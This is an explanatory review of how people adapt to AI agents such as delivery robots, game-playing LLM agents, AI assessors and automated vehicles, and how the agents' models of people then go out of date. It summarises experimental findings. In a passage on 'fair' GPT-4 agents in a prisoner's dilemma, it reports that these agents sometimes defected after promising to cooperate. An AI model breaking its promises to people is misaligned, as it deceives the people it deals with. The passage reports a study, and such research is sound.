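# How people adapt to AI agents, and how the agents then misjudge them

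## The problem and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that acts among people, such as an automated car in traffic, a recommender that picks the next video, or a partner in a cooperative game. It needs a description of how those people behave, which its makers usually base on data recorded before the agent was introduced. As people learn what the agent tends to do, they adapt their behavior to it, and the description goes out of date. People can also misjudge the agent, and a change in either the agent's description of people or people's beliefs about the agent affects the other. Roboticists, traffic engineers, economists and machine-learning researchers have all encountered this problem, mostly under different names.

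### The loop in four steps

Suppose a company wants a delivery robot to drive on city pavements, but its only footage is of couriers pushing trolleys about the size of the robot. In that footage, 80 of every 100 pedestrians who meet a trolley head-on step aside. The company uses this footage to train a human model, which is the agent's learned or assumed description of how people behave. This model is crude, because it gives every oncoming pedestrian the same 80% chance of stepping aside.

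The company then deploys the robot with one fixed safety rule, to stop whenever someone is within a metre of its front. For about a week the human model does well. People don't know the robot yet, so they treat it like a trolley, and about 80 in 100 step aside.

Over time, the regulars on the street see the robot stop again and again, and they conclude that it always will. That conclusion is a mental model, a person's picture of how the agent works and what it will do. The term comes from cognitive psychology, and the workshop paper *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes mental models as something people build through interaction, on top of what they already knew and expected. A mental model can be simple, since a pedestrian can know that the robot stops without knowing how its sensors work. Once people expect it to stop, they no longer bother to step aside. This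 is behavioural adaptation, a change people make in their behaviour because they are dealing with an agent and not a human courier.

In the fourth step, the human model no longer fits how people behave, even though nobody has changed the code. By the third month only 30 in 100 pedestrians step aside, but the model still gives an 80% probability that they will. The robot therefore drives at full speed towards people who don't intend to move, brakes hard one metre away and stays there. If the company now retrains the model on new footage, the robot will drive differently, people will notice that too, and the sequence will start again.

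*AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same problem for robots that share a workplace with people. At first, a person keeps well away from the robot. After watching it avoid collisions, the person gains confidence and passes closer, which is quicker for everyone. But a robot with a non-adaptive human model keeps planning inefficient paths.

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), a paper on training robots with simulated people, distinguishes open-loop models, which generate human actions without regard to what the robot does, from interactive ones, in which the simulated person responds to the robot. An interactive model is better, but it can still go out of date if it leaves out how people's reactions change. For example, it can correctly have pedestrians step aside the first time they meet the robot, but still have them do so at the same rate at the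 hundredth meeting.

### Calibration and best response

Measuring the damage requires two terms. The first, calibration, is agreement between the probabilities an agent states and how often the events happen. In the standard example, also used in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. Formally, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p(x) be the probability the agent states in situation x. The agent is perfectly calibrated if E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that it outputs. This means that the event happens in a fraction v of the cases where the agent states probability v.

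For the robot, v is 0.8. In the first week the observed fraction is also 0.8, so the model is perfectly calibrated. In the third month the fraction is 0.3, and the model is off by 50 percentage points. Calibration is defined relative to a particular distribution of cases, so a predictor can lose it without changing. A calibrated model can also be uninformative about individual cases. If a model output 30% for every pedestrian in the third month, it would be calibrated but wouldn't help identify which pedestrians will move.

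A best response is the policy that does best against a given policy of the other party. Suppose the pedestrian loses 2 seconds by stepping aside. Walking straight on loses no time if the other party stops, but if it doesn't, the pedestrian gets a bruised shin, which we can treat as equivalent to losing 30 seconds. If couriers with trolleys fail to stop one time in ten, walking on loses the equivalent of 0.1 × 30 = 3 seconds on average, so stepping aside is the best response. Against a robot that always stops, walking on loses nothing and becomes the best response. The switch comes at a failure rate of one in fifteen. The pedestrian's best response changes only because the other party's policy does, since the pedestrian still minds delay and injury as much as before.

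The robot can slow down early, which always delays it by 1 second, or keep its speed, which causes no delay if the pedestrian steps aside and 4 seconds of braking and restarting if not. When 80% of pedestrians step aside, keeping speed causes an average delay of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 seconds and is the better option. When 30% do, the average delay is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 seconds, and the robot should slow early. But its human model still puts the figure at 80%, so it keeps its speed and loses an average of 1.8 seconds more per meeting than if it slowed early. An agent best-responds to its model of people, so their actual behavior affects its choice only to the extent that the model is accurate.

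### Three ways to be wrong

When a robot and a pedestrian end up stuck nose to nose, the cause can lie in different places.

The agent may misjudge people, as the robot does in its third month. Engineers can remedy this by using newer data or a human model that can change.

People may misjudge the agent. A pedestrian who has learned that the robot always stops may step out from between two parked vans, where the robot can't see anyone until it is too late. Better data about pedestrians would not prevent this accident, because it would happen even if the robot's human model were faultless. Preventing this kind of error requires a robot whose limits people can see. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that people in human-robot teams often begin with an inaccurate model of what the robot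 can do, and adapt to it only in part as they watch it work. The two errors also tend to differ in character. According to *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025), people attribute to an AI mental states that it lacks, while the AI fits a statistical model to human behaviour.

Or each side may adjust to how the other used to behave. Suppose the company retrains its robots on footage from the third month, when people walked straight on. In the fourth month, the robots no longer stop in front of people but steer round them to the robot's right, predicting that people will keep walking straight. Meanwhile, the regulars have grown tired of robots stopping at their feet and have started stepping round them, to their own left. The robot's right is the pedestrian's left, so the two meet again, even though each had correctly learned how the other behaved the month before.

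This last failure is the hardest to see, because an audit of either party alone would show that it updated sensibly on good evidence. The failure arises in what researchers who study conversation with AI systems call mutual theory of mind. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) summarises this as each party holding a theory of the other's mind and revising it from the other's feedback. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024), which explores the idea through invented scenarios, warns that discrepancies between a person's model of the AI and the AI's model of the person can make a conversation break down, sometimes with material consequences. The discrepancy remains after both revise their models if each has revised to fit behaviour that the other has since changed.

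Few studies are set up to detect that. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that neither side adapts in 23, only the AI adapts in 8, only the person adapts in 12, and both adapt in 7. The two sides can also adapt at different speeds. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can change a model in days, while human skills and routines take weeks to years to shift. On a pavement, people could easily be the faster side, if pedestrians learn in a week and the company retrains once a quarter. Either way, what one side has learned stops matching what the other now does.

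### Induced shift, ordinary change and exploitation

Pedestrians' behaviour would change over time even if the company had deployed nothing, because snow narrows the pavement, a school opens nearby or the population ages. An induced shift, by contrast, is a change in an agent's input data caused by the agent's own presence or policy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the closely related term "auto-induced distributional shift" for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a hospital. An ageing population changes the patients a predictive model is used on, but the model doesn't cause that change, whereas a triage system may itself alter the pattern in which patients arrive.

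The test is counterfactual, meaning that we check whether the change would have happened without the agent. For the robot, one could film people meeting courier trolleys on the same street in the third month. If they still step aside for trolleys 80 times in 100, snow and schools don't explain the change. The test is imperfect, since habits learned with robots may carry over to trolleys, but it is much better than using only the robot's logs, where the two kinds of change look alike.

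Unlike snow, pedestrians react when the company retrains the robot, because it then drives differently and gives them something new to adapt to. Machine-learning researchers study this as performative prediction, where deploying a predictor changes the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a forecast of light traffic that turns out wrong because it draws drivers onto the road.

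Trivedi and colleagues express the difference in the notation of sequential decision-making, which usually treats P(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, as fixed. For the robot, s is "pedestrian ahead", a is "keep rolling" and s′ is "path clear". The probability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3, although the pavement and the laws of motion haven't changed, because it now depends on how people respond to the robot's own policy. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that an optimiser undermines itself faster the more aggressively it exploits regularities in past data. That may hold for pricing software or a booking system, but an optimiser can also undermine itself without being aggressive, as the delivery robot did when people learned to rely on its caution.

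The average can also change even if no one acts differently when they meet the robot. Suppose commuters step aside 90% of the time and schoolchildren 40%, and commuters make up four fifths of the people on the street. The overall rate is 80%. If most commuters start taking another street to avoid the robot, and schoolchildren come to make up four fifths of the people, the rate drops to 50%, even though each group steps aside as often as before. This is still an induced shift, but a company that concluded pedestrians had grown bolder would try to fix the wrong problem.

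Some of the people who change merely adjust. A woman who used to give the robot two metres and now gives it half a metre has correctly learned that she can pass closer, and the robot loses nothing. Others exploit the agent, which means they take an advantage that its predictable caution or generosity makes safe to take. A man who walks into the robot's path because it will stop saves himself 2 seconds and delays the robot by 4. He need not mean any harm, or even think about it. As an example of exploiting generosity, Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who knows that a "high-risk" label brings extra follow-up care and exaggerates symptoms to get it. Adjustment and exploitation make the human model's predictions equally unreliable, but they differ in what would make them stop. Exploitation depends on the advantage staying safe, so people would soon do it less if the robot sometimes failed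 to stop, though the danger to people would be unacceptable.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had this argument half a century ago, when governments were testing policies on large statistical models of the economy fitted to past data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that such tests were invalid however well the models fitted. Relations estimated under one policy can fail under another, because the equations summarise the decisions of households and firms, and those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms have more reason to buy now if they expect the credit to lapse than if they think it permanent. On his figures, a frequent but short-lived credit moves the desired stock of capital about seven times as much as a permanent one, so an estimate that assumes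 permanence can be badly wrong. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, helped by constant refitting, but he held that this success was no evidence about the effects of a new policy. In the same way, weekly retraining might keep the robot's figure close to the truth without showing the company what pedestrians would do if the robot no longer always stopped. Lucas proposed estimating how behaviour varies with the rule the government follows, which is feasible only where people know the rule. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence".

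Traffic researchers now face the same difficulty with simulators, the software in which companies test automated cars. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that models of human drivers learn from passively recorded logs, but a simulator has to predict what those drivers would have done if the automated car had behaved differently. Most current methods also leave out how drivers adapt as they meet more automated cars. There are not yet large datasets that track this adaptation as the share of automated cars rises. Among other things, the survey suggests sending out automated cars to deliberately test how people respond.

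## How people form a picture of an AI and change what they do

Behavioural scientists have already run small versions of the test that traffic researchers want, in which they fix what an AI does and record how people respond. Such experiments can separate what a person expects the AI to do from what the person is willing to do to it, a distinction that a robot's logs don't show. A pedestrian who walks straight at a delivery robot expects it to stop, but must also not mind holding it up. People's expectations can come from assumptions about AI in general that they held before meeting a particular one, and dealing with it may or may not correct those assumptions.

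### The trust game and the prisoner's dilemma

Much of the evidence comes from economic games, in which two players earn points that the experimenters convert into money. In the trust game, a first mover can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate and leave the outcome to a responder. The responder can then cooperate, which gives each player 70, or defect, which gives the responder 100 and the first mover nothing. First movers gain from cooperating only if the responder also cooperates, so their choice depends on what they expect the responder to do. Responders already know that the first mover has cooperated, so they are certain to get 30 extra points if they defect. Their only reason not to is regard for the other player or for a norm.

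In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 70 points, and if both defect, each gets 30. If only one defects, that player gets 100 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore gets 30 more points by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors each get less than half of what two cooperators get.

Suppose a player's regard for their partner is w, meaning that they value each point the partner earns as much as w points of their own. A responder in the trust game cooperates if 70 + 70w > 100, so w must be above 3/7, or about 0.43. The threshold is the same in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers the player's score by 30 points and raises the partner's by 70, whatever the partner does. Someone whose w is 0.6 for a stranger and 0.2 for a machine will cooperate with the stranger and defect against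 the machine, even if they expect both to behave the same way.

### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with nearly 2,000 online workers to test whether people cooperate less with machines because they distrust them, or because they expect machines to cooperate and feel freer to take advantage of them. Each participant played one game once, against an anonymous human or an AI. In the first four experiments, the instructions described the AI as being developed to reason much like a human, and it cooperated about as often as the human players had.

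The 403 participants in the trust game showed no sign of distrusting the AI. First movers cooperated with the AI 78% of the time and with humans 74%. Among responders, 83% expected the AI to cooperate and 79% expected a human to. But when the first mover had cooperated, 75% of responders cooperated with a human and only 34% with the AI. The odds of cooperating with the AI were about a sixth of the odds with a human (odds ratio 0.17, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.34). Karpus and colleagues named this greater willingness to exploit a cooperative AI than a cooperative human "algorithm exploitation".

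In the prisoner's dilemma, with 201 participants, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with the AI. The gap came from people who expected their partner to cooperate, of whom 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI. Among people who expected defection, the rates were about the same, with 7 of 41 cooperating with a human and 8 of 49 with the AI. A fixed w can't explain this, because it makes the partner's choice irrelevant. People seem to return the cooperation they expect, but less so when the partner is an AI.

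The evidence is much stronger for the trust game than for the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.028). The same was true of the drop in cooperation from 69% to 56% among 204 participants in Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game and Chicken with new descriptions of the AI, the trust-game result held up with 422 participants, but in Chicken cooperation rose and exploitation shrank. They attributed the change in Chicken partly to people being more cautious during the Covid-19 pandemic.

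They also devised a game that makes exploitation easy to recognize. Partway through, the second player can either stop or take a risk to help the first player, but can't earn more by taking the risk than by stopping. If the second player takes the risk, the first player either splits four stars evenly, at 50 cents a star, or takes all four. Of the 326 participants, 100 reached this decision as the first player. When a human had taken the risk, 43% split the stars, compared with 22% when the AI had. Those who kept everything felt less guilty if their partner was an AI.

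Guilt is one possible reason for the gap. Karpus and colleagues suggest another, that people may not see a machine's cooperation as a sacrifice. A person who cooperates has resisted a temptation, but an AI may seem to do only what its makers built it to do, so people feel they have nothing to repay.

### Japan and the United States

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, translated the instructions for the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma and gave them to 600 people in Japan. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the games in the earlier study.

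| Share who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-game responders, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust-game responders, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Among trust-game responders, the odds ratio for cooperation with AI versus human partners was 3.9 times as high in Japan as in the United States (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 10.6), so the two countries seem to differ. But the data can't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that exploitation of the AI is absent in Japan. Japanese responders still cooperated 10 percentage points less with the AI than with humans, and the confidence interval for their odds ratio, 0.33 to 1.28, is consistent with either no exploitation or a good deal of it.

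Players in Japan who had exploited the AI also felt guiltier about it, reporting average guilt of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. The study didn't test whether Japanese traditions that ascribe souls to objects explain the difference, and surveys of attitudes to robots in Japan have had conflicting results. Because of such differences, a human model fitted to people in one country may be inaccurate for people in another from the start.

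### When the AI decides for a real person

An AI has no use for money, so a responder who takes all 100 points may feel that nobody has lost anything. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) made sure that a person stood to lose money, by having an early version of ChatGPT make decisions for a participant who received the payoff. Of the 3,552 people in the study, 2,905 played five games and the rest tried to tell AI decisions from human ones. About 1,900 of the players made each decision twice, once for a human deciding on the other side and once for ChatGPT.

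In all five games, people's choices toward ChatGPT lowered payoffs. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%. In the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 10 units and the other can reject the split, the average offer fell from 4.81 to 4.53. In a coordination game, in which both players earn more if they name the same planet, the share who picked the most popular planet fell from 69% to 60%. An index that combines all the decisions by their effect on payoffs fell from 0.69 to 0.65, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

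Here people did distrust the AI. Only 62% of first movers in the trust game cooperated with ChatGPT, against 74% with a human, and participants also rated it as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. This conflicts with the 2021 finding, but results from a third game, the stag hunt, suggest that the earlier experiments may have been too small to detect the distrust. In that game, players do best by cooperating with a partner who cooperates, so they gain nothing by exploiting anyone, and the obvious reason to defect is distrust. Karpus and colleagues found that cooperation fell from 86% with humans to 80% with an AI, but with 205 participants they couldn't distinguish the drop from chance. Dvorak and colleagues found a drop of the same size, from 76% to 70%, which was clearly significant in their much larger sample. The description of the AI may matter too, since people have more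 confidence in an AI that "reasons much as humans do" than in one introduced by the name of a chatbot.

The distrust was also mistaken, at least in part. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so average payoffs in both games rose when it took part, despite how people treated it. Participants couldn't discover this because the experimenters gave no feedback between games. Having used ChatGPT before didn't significantly reduce the loss either, so familiarity with a chatbot did not give people an accurate picture of how it plays.

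### Why unconditional cooperation drew less

The philosopher Ophelia Deroy, senior author of the 2021 study, drew a broad conclusion from it in the LMU press release *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*: people will use a robot selfishly once they realise that it cooperates "no matter what". But the AI in those experiments cooperated only about as often as people do. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that did cooperate no matter what.

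The preprint *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in every round. Before choosing, the two partners exchanged four short messages. Some students played with other students, and the rest played with agents running on the language model GPT-4 with one of three personas. In the prompts, which the preprint includes, the cooperative agent was told to maximise both players' payoffs and the selfish agent only its own. The fair agent was told to maximise its own payoff but also to care about fairness, putting its own interests somewhat ahead of its partner's. No prompt mentioned keeping or breaking promises. The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, the selfish ones mostly defected, and the fair ones usually cooperated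 but sometimes defected after promising to cooperate.

When students knew their partners were machines, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as students cooperated with each other (a non-significant difference of 0.11 standard deviations, p = 0.3). They cooperated less with cooperative agents than with humans, by 0.52 standard deviations, and less still with selfish agents, by 0.97.

Neither the payoffs nor dislike explains why the cooperative agents did worse than the fair ones. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the other player got 10. Defecting therefore gained a student 10 points if the partner cooperated and 30 if the partner defected. Fair agents sometimes defected, so a student who cared only about points had more reason to defect against them than against the cooperative agents. As for dislike,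 students rated the cooperative agents as more likable and trustworthy than humans.

Wang and colleagues propose that the reason is reciprocity. People tend to cooperate with partners who are willing to cooperate but would stop if they got nothing back. An agent that cooperates regardless isn't offering an exchange, so a person who defects against it isn't breaking an agreement. The students' beliefs about each other fit this account. They were offered a bonus for accurately estimating how often other participants had cooperated. Students who had met fair agents gave estimates 0.65 standard deviations higher than those in human pairs. Students who had met cooperative agents were split between expecting other participants to exploit the agents and expecting them to reciprocate. This estimate correlated more strongly with a student's own cooperation than anything else in the questionnaire did.

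This is still a hypothesis, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the evidence for the mechanism is correlational. Students who cooperate may just assume that others are like them. The paper also includes a curve on which human cooperation first rises and then falls as agents break more promises. The rise may largely reflect the difference between cooperative and fair agents, because the curve pools all three personas, so it doesn't establish that designing agents to break a few promises would increase cooperation. The fair persona also changed what the agents wrote. Fair agents reached an agreement to cooperate more often than human pairs did, but students broke their promises to fair agents more often than to other students. Students therefore treated fair agents differently from humans, even though the overall cooperation rates match, because these two small differences roughly cancel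 out.

### Guessing what an AI rewards

Job candidates seldom know what the assessor is looking for, so they have a harder guess to make than players in a game. People change what they do when they know that an AI learns from their choices or believe that it has already predicted them, and even when it only assesses them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, call this last case the AI assessment effect and report twelve studies of it with 13,342 participants. People who are told that an AI will assess them present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than they do for a human assessor.

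In several studies, people presented themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI assessor than when they expected a human. In a field test on the freelancing site Upwork, 278 people applied for a job as an event planner and rated themselves from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical). The average was 4.41 when the advertisement announced an AI assessor and 4.02 when it announced a human, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, although the researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which advertisement. In a controlled study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and reported how analytically they would approach a task, and the difference was 0.44 standard deviations. In a sample of 1,166 people that matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, the difference was 0.30, and the effect was just as strong among people who knew more about AI.

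Goergen and colleagues trace the effect to a lay belief that AI values analysis over emotion and intuition. In the college study, participants held this belief much more strongly about the AI than about the human assessor, by 1.23 standard deviations. To test whether the belief causes the behaviour, the researchers had 2,321 people rank four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. The ten best performers would get places in a research pool. One group first had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and in that group the effect disappeared. In a further study with 2,370 people, one group read that it was a misjudgment to think an algorithm can't process emotions, and had to give a reason why it might focus on them. These people ranked the analytical attributes lower than people who expected a human assessor did. These experiments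 provide firmer evidence than the games that beliefs change behaviour, because the researchers manipulated the belief.

The AI did not have to reward analytical candidates for this to happen. Participants had seen no scores and learned nothing from its past decisions. Unlike the regulars on the pavement, who adapted after watching the robot stop, they adapted before the agent had done anything, and to an agent they had partly imagined. If an employer trains an AI on applications written for human recruiters, the AI's model of applicants will be out of date on the first day, because new applicants will be writing for a machine.

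In a study by Goergen and colleagues, 1,138 participants answered on two occasions. Those who expected no assessment rated their analytical approach at 5.42 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Expecting an AI therefore moved people further from their ordinary self-description than expecting a human did. If an employer accepted only candidates who scored above 6, 27% of participants would be accepted under AI assessment but not under human assessment. The cut-off is arbitrary and the scores are self-reports, but the study found similar patterns at other thresholds. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision, as some employers tell candidates, weakened the effect but did not remove it.

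### Working for an AI grader

Real work takes more effort to adjust than a self-description. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs. Half knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and half knew that a human graduate would. Both groups were told to make the captions interesting, effortful and accurate. A caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar. Workers competed only with others who had the same kind of grader, so it didn't matter to them whether an AI would be more lenient.

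People with an AI grader wrote longer captions in less time. Their captions averaged 251 characters, compared with 229 for people without one, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, and took 85 seconds rather than 94. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for the others, which suggests they got help from other tools about twice as often.

It is less clear whether the work got worse. ChatGPT and three graduate students graded all the captions out of 9. Among captions of equal length, those written for an AI grader were worse by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations, depending on who graded and how. Without the adjustment for length, ChatGPT still gave higher marks to the captions written for humans (6.32 to 6.05), but the graduate students gave higher marks to those written for ChatGPT (5.07 to 4.97). The adjustment is debatable because writing for an AI rather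 than a human affected the length of the captions, and longer captions can be better. Judging by the graduate students' marks, an employer who cares about the finished caption rather than quality per character might have lost nothing.

Almog and colleagues suspect that workers kept captions short for human graders because they thought humans prefer concise writing. If so, the workers had a false picture of their human graders too, because an extra 100 characters raised the human marks by about 1 point and ChatGPT's by only 0.5. Workers with a human grader also cared more about their scores. When asked how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, they averaged 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for workers graded by ChatGPT.

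### Payment, labels and repeated meetings

The stakes in these studies were low. Betraying a partner in the 2021 trust game earned a responder an extra 60 cents, and it is unclear whether people would behave the same way with a month's wages at stake. It may matter more who bears the loss. In repeat experiments of the trust game, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and exploitation persisted. But when Dvorak and colleagues had ChatGPT play for an identifiable participant, responders returned only 8% less to it than to a human, whereas in 2021 the share of responders who cooperated fell by more than half with an AI partner. The designs differ in too many ways to attribute the whole contrast to the human beneficiary, but it is consistent with people holding back when a person bears the loss. In the assessment studies, the effect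 was small when the incentives were real. When 1,789 people ranked their attributes for admission to a research pool, the correlation between type of assessor and ranking was 0.11, equivalent to roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

Hiding whether a partner is an AI removes the beliefs people bring with them, but it doesn't stop them from learning how the agent behaves. Dvorak and colleagues found no drop in payoffs when participants didn't know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, even though they thought others were likely to delegate. Wang and colleagues told participants only that their partners might be humans or machines, and the cooperative agents still drew less cooperation than humans did. Feedback probably explains the difference. Dvorak's participants never saw what their partners chose, so a label was their only information about who was deciding. Wang's participants saw the outcome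 of every round and could notice that their partners never defected.

The most serious limit of these games is that no participant knowingly met the same agent twice. Someone who exploits a stranger once risks no retaliation and gains no reputation. Repetition could make people more careful if the agent can withhold cooperation later, or bolder if they find that it never does. Karpus and colleagues cite earlier experiments with repeated games in which algorithms learned to get people to cooperate, until the people found out that they were playing with a machine. Evidence about the longer run comes mainly from simulations. In *The art of compensation*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) modelled groups that must collect enough contributions to avert a shared loss. Some members copy whichever behaviour earns the highest payoff, while some artificial agents behave in a fixed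 way. When the risk of loss was high and the agents contributed reliably, the adaptive members largely stopped contributing. When the agents contributed little, the adaptive members made up the difference. The simulated members had no guilt or norms, so the results describe how people would come to behave if they responded only to payoffs.

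## What traffic studies measure when drivers and pedestrians meet automated cars

Road users can meet the same kind of agent every day for years, unlike players in a one-off economic game, and they risk a crash if they misjudge it. Automated vehicles (AVs) already share some American streets with human-driven vehicles (HDVs), so researchers can compare how people behave towards each. They have used driving simulators, field tests with real cars and recordings from public roads. In a simulator, researchers can control exactly what the AV does, but participants can't get hurt. Recordings from public roads show how people behave when the danger is real, but researchers can't choose who meets an AV or ask drivers what they were thinking.

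### Accepted gap, time headway and time to collision

The accepted gap is the distance or time that a driver or pedestrian treats as enough to move in front of a vehicle. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of people crossing in front of automated trucks, defines gap acceptance as a pedestrian's decision to take or refuse a gap between two approaching vehicles. A recording shows only the gaps people took, which depend on the gaps available as well as on how bold people are. Someone who would accept a 6-metre gap will be recorded taking a 12-metre one if the road is half empty. To measure boldness separately, researchers estimate the critical gap, the smallest gap a person would accept.

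Time headway is the time a following vehicle needs to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. A car travelling 30 metres behind another at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) has a headway of 2 seconds. Some studies measure from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. Others measure from front to front, which includes the length of the leading car and adds about a third of a second at that speed.

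Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 30 metres behind one travelling at 12, the gap closes at 3 metres per second and the time to collision is 10 seconds. If the leader is at least as fast as the follower, the gap isn't closing and there is no time to collision. A short gap can therefore be fairly safe, as when a faster car moves in just ahead and pulls away.

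### Simulator studies

An early study, from 2017, found that drivers adapted little to automated cars. The UK's Transport Research Laboratory had people drive through a simulation of London's Greenwich Peninsula, and varied how many of the other cars were automated and how easy the automated ones were to recognise. According to Traffic Technology Today, most participants overtook and pulled out just as they would among ordinary cars. A few pulled out into smaller gaps at junctions when more of the traffic was automated, though not necessarily in front of an automated car. Nick Reed, the laboratory's academy director, suggested that people found automated cars hard to recognise or didn't yet understand how they behave. If so, drivers were relying on what they expected of ordinary cars.

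Later simulator studies found that drivers changed their behavior, but not all in the same direction. In *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022) told 18 people in Sweden that the red cars on a simulated motorway were automated and the black ones were not. When participants joined from a slip road, they followed other cars by an average of 2.3 seconds among human-driven cars and 1.3 seconds among automated ones. When they started on the motorway itself, the average rose from 3.0 seconds among human-driven cars to 3.5 among automated ones. In both settings, some participants followed more closely among automated cars and others less closely. The simulated automated cars also drove more slowly and left more space than the human-driven ones, so participants may have been responding to calmer traffic rather than to automation itself.

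People can also copy what they see. Aramrattana and colleagues describe an earlier simulator experiment in which a platoon of AVs drove in the next lane. Participants kept shorter headways when the AVs were 0.3 seconds apart than when they were 1.4 seconds apart. This is behavioural adaptation, but the drivers weren't taking advantage of the AVs, which were in a different lane.

In the newest of these studies, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 63 people drove a virtual motorway on which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other vehicles were automated trucks. As the share of trucks rose from 20% to 80%, the share of following time that participants spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because participants always left more room behind a truck than behind a car, and the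 time they spent behind trucks rose from 8% to 48% of their following time. Their gaps behind any given type of vehicle didn't change. A modeller who missed this would wrongly model drivers as becoming more cautious as automation spreads. The experiment can't show whether people kept back from the trucks because they were large or because they were automated.

### The Delft field test

Most of these studies changed both what people believed about the other car and how it drove. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) changed only the belief. On a quiet 3 km road in the Netherlands, 18 men in their own cars repeatedly met a Toyota Prius, which the same professional driver drove in the same way every time. In some runs, the Prius looked like an ordinary car. In others, it had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving"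 sticker on the side, and the driver kept his hands low on the steering wheel.

In each run, the participant waited at the roadside as the Prius approached at 40 km/h. He lowered his hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out in front of it. He then followed the Prius for about a minute, until it slowed down and gave him a reason to overtake.

The men indicated significantly smaller critical gaps when the Prius looked automated. When following, half of them kept a longer headway behind the supposed AV than behind the ordinary car and half kept a shorter one, so there was no consistent change. Soni and colleagues point out that the differences appeared only when the participant was in front of the AV, which would then have to brake if something went wrong. A driver who follows another car has to keep a safe distance himself. This fits the idea that people leave more of the work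 of avoiding a crash to the AV.

Before the last three runs with the supposed AV, the researchers gave about half the men a text saying that the car drove very safely and predicted other road users accurately. The rest read that it couldn't always detect its surroundings. In the first group, the average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, and the men pulled back in 1.3 seconds ahead of the AV after overtaking it, compared with 1.7 seconds without the text. In the second group, the critical gap barely changed, from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds. The men told the researchers they felt safe anyway because a person in the car could take over.

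The effect of the text is uncertain. The two groups' critical gaps were already 2 seconds apart before anyone had read it, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant before or after reading. The main result is firmer, but it is based on a hand gesture. Nobody pulled out, so lowering a hand a second late carried no risk. At 40 km/h, a gap of 7.59 seconds is about 84 metres, so even the smaller gaps were large. The participants were experienced drivers, and most worked in science or engineering.

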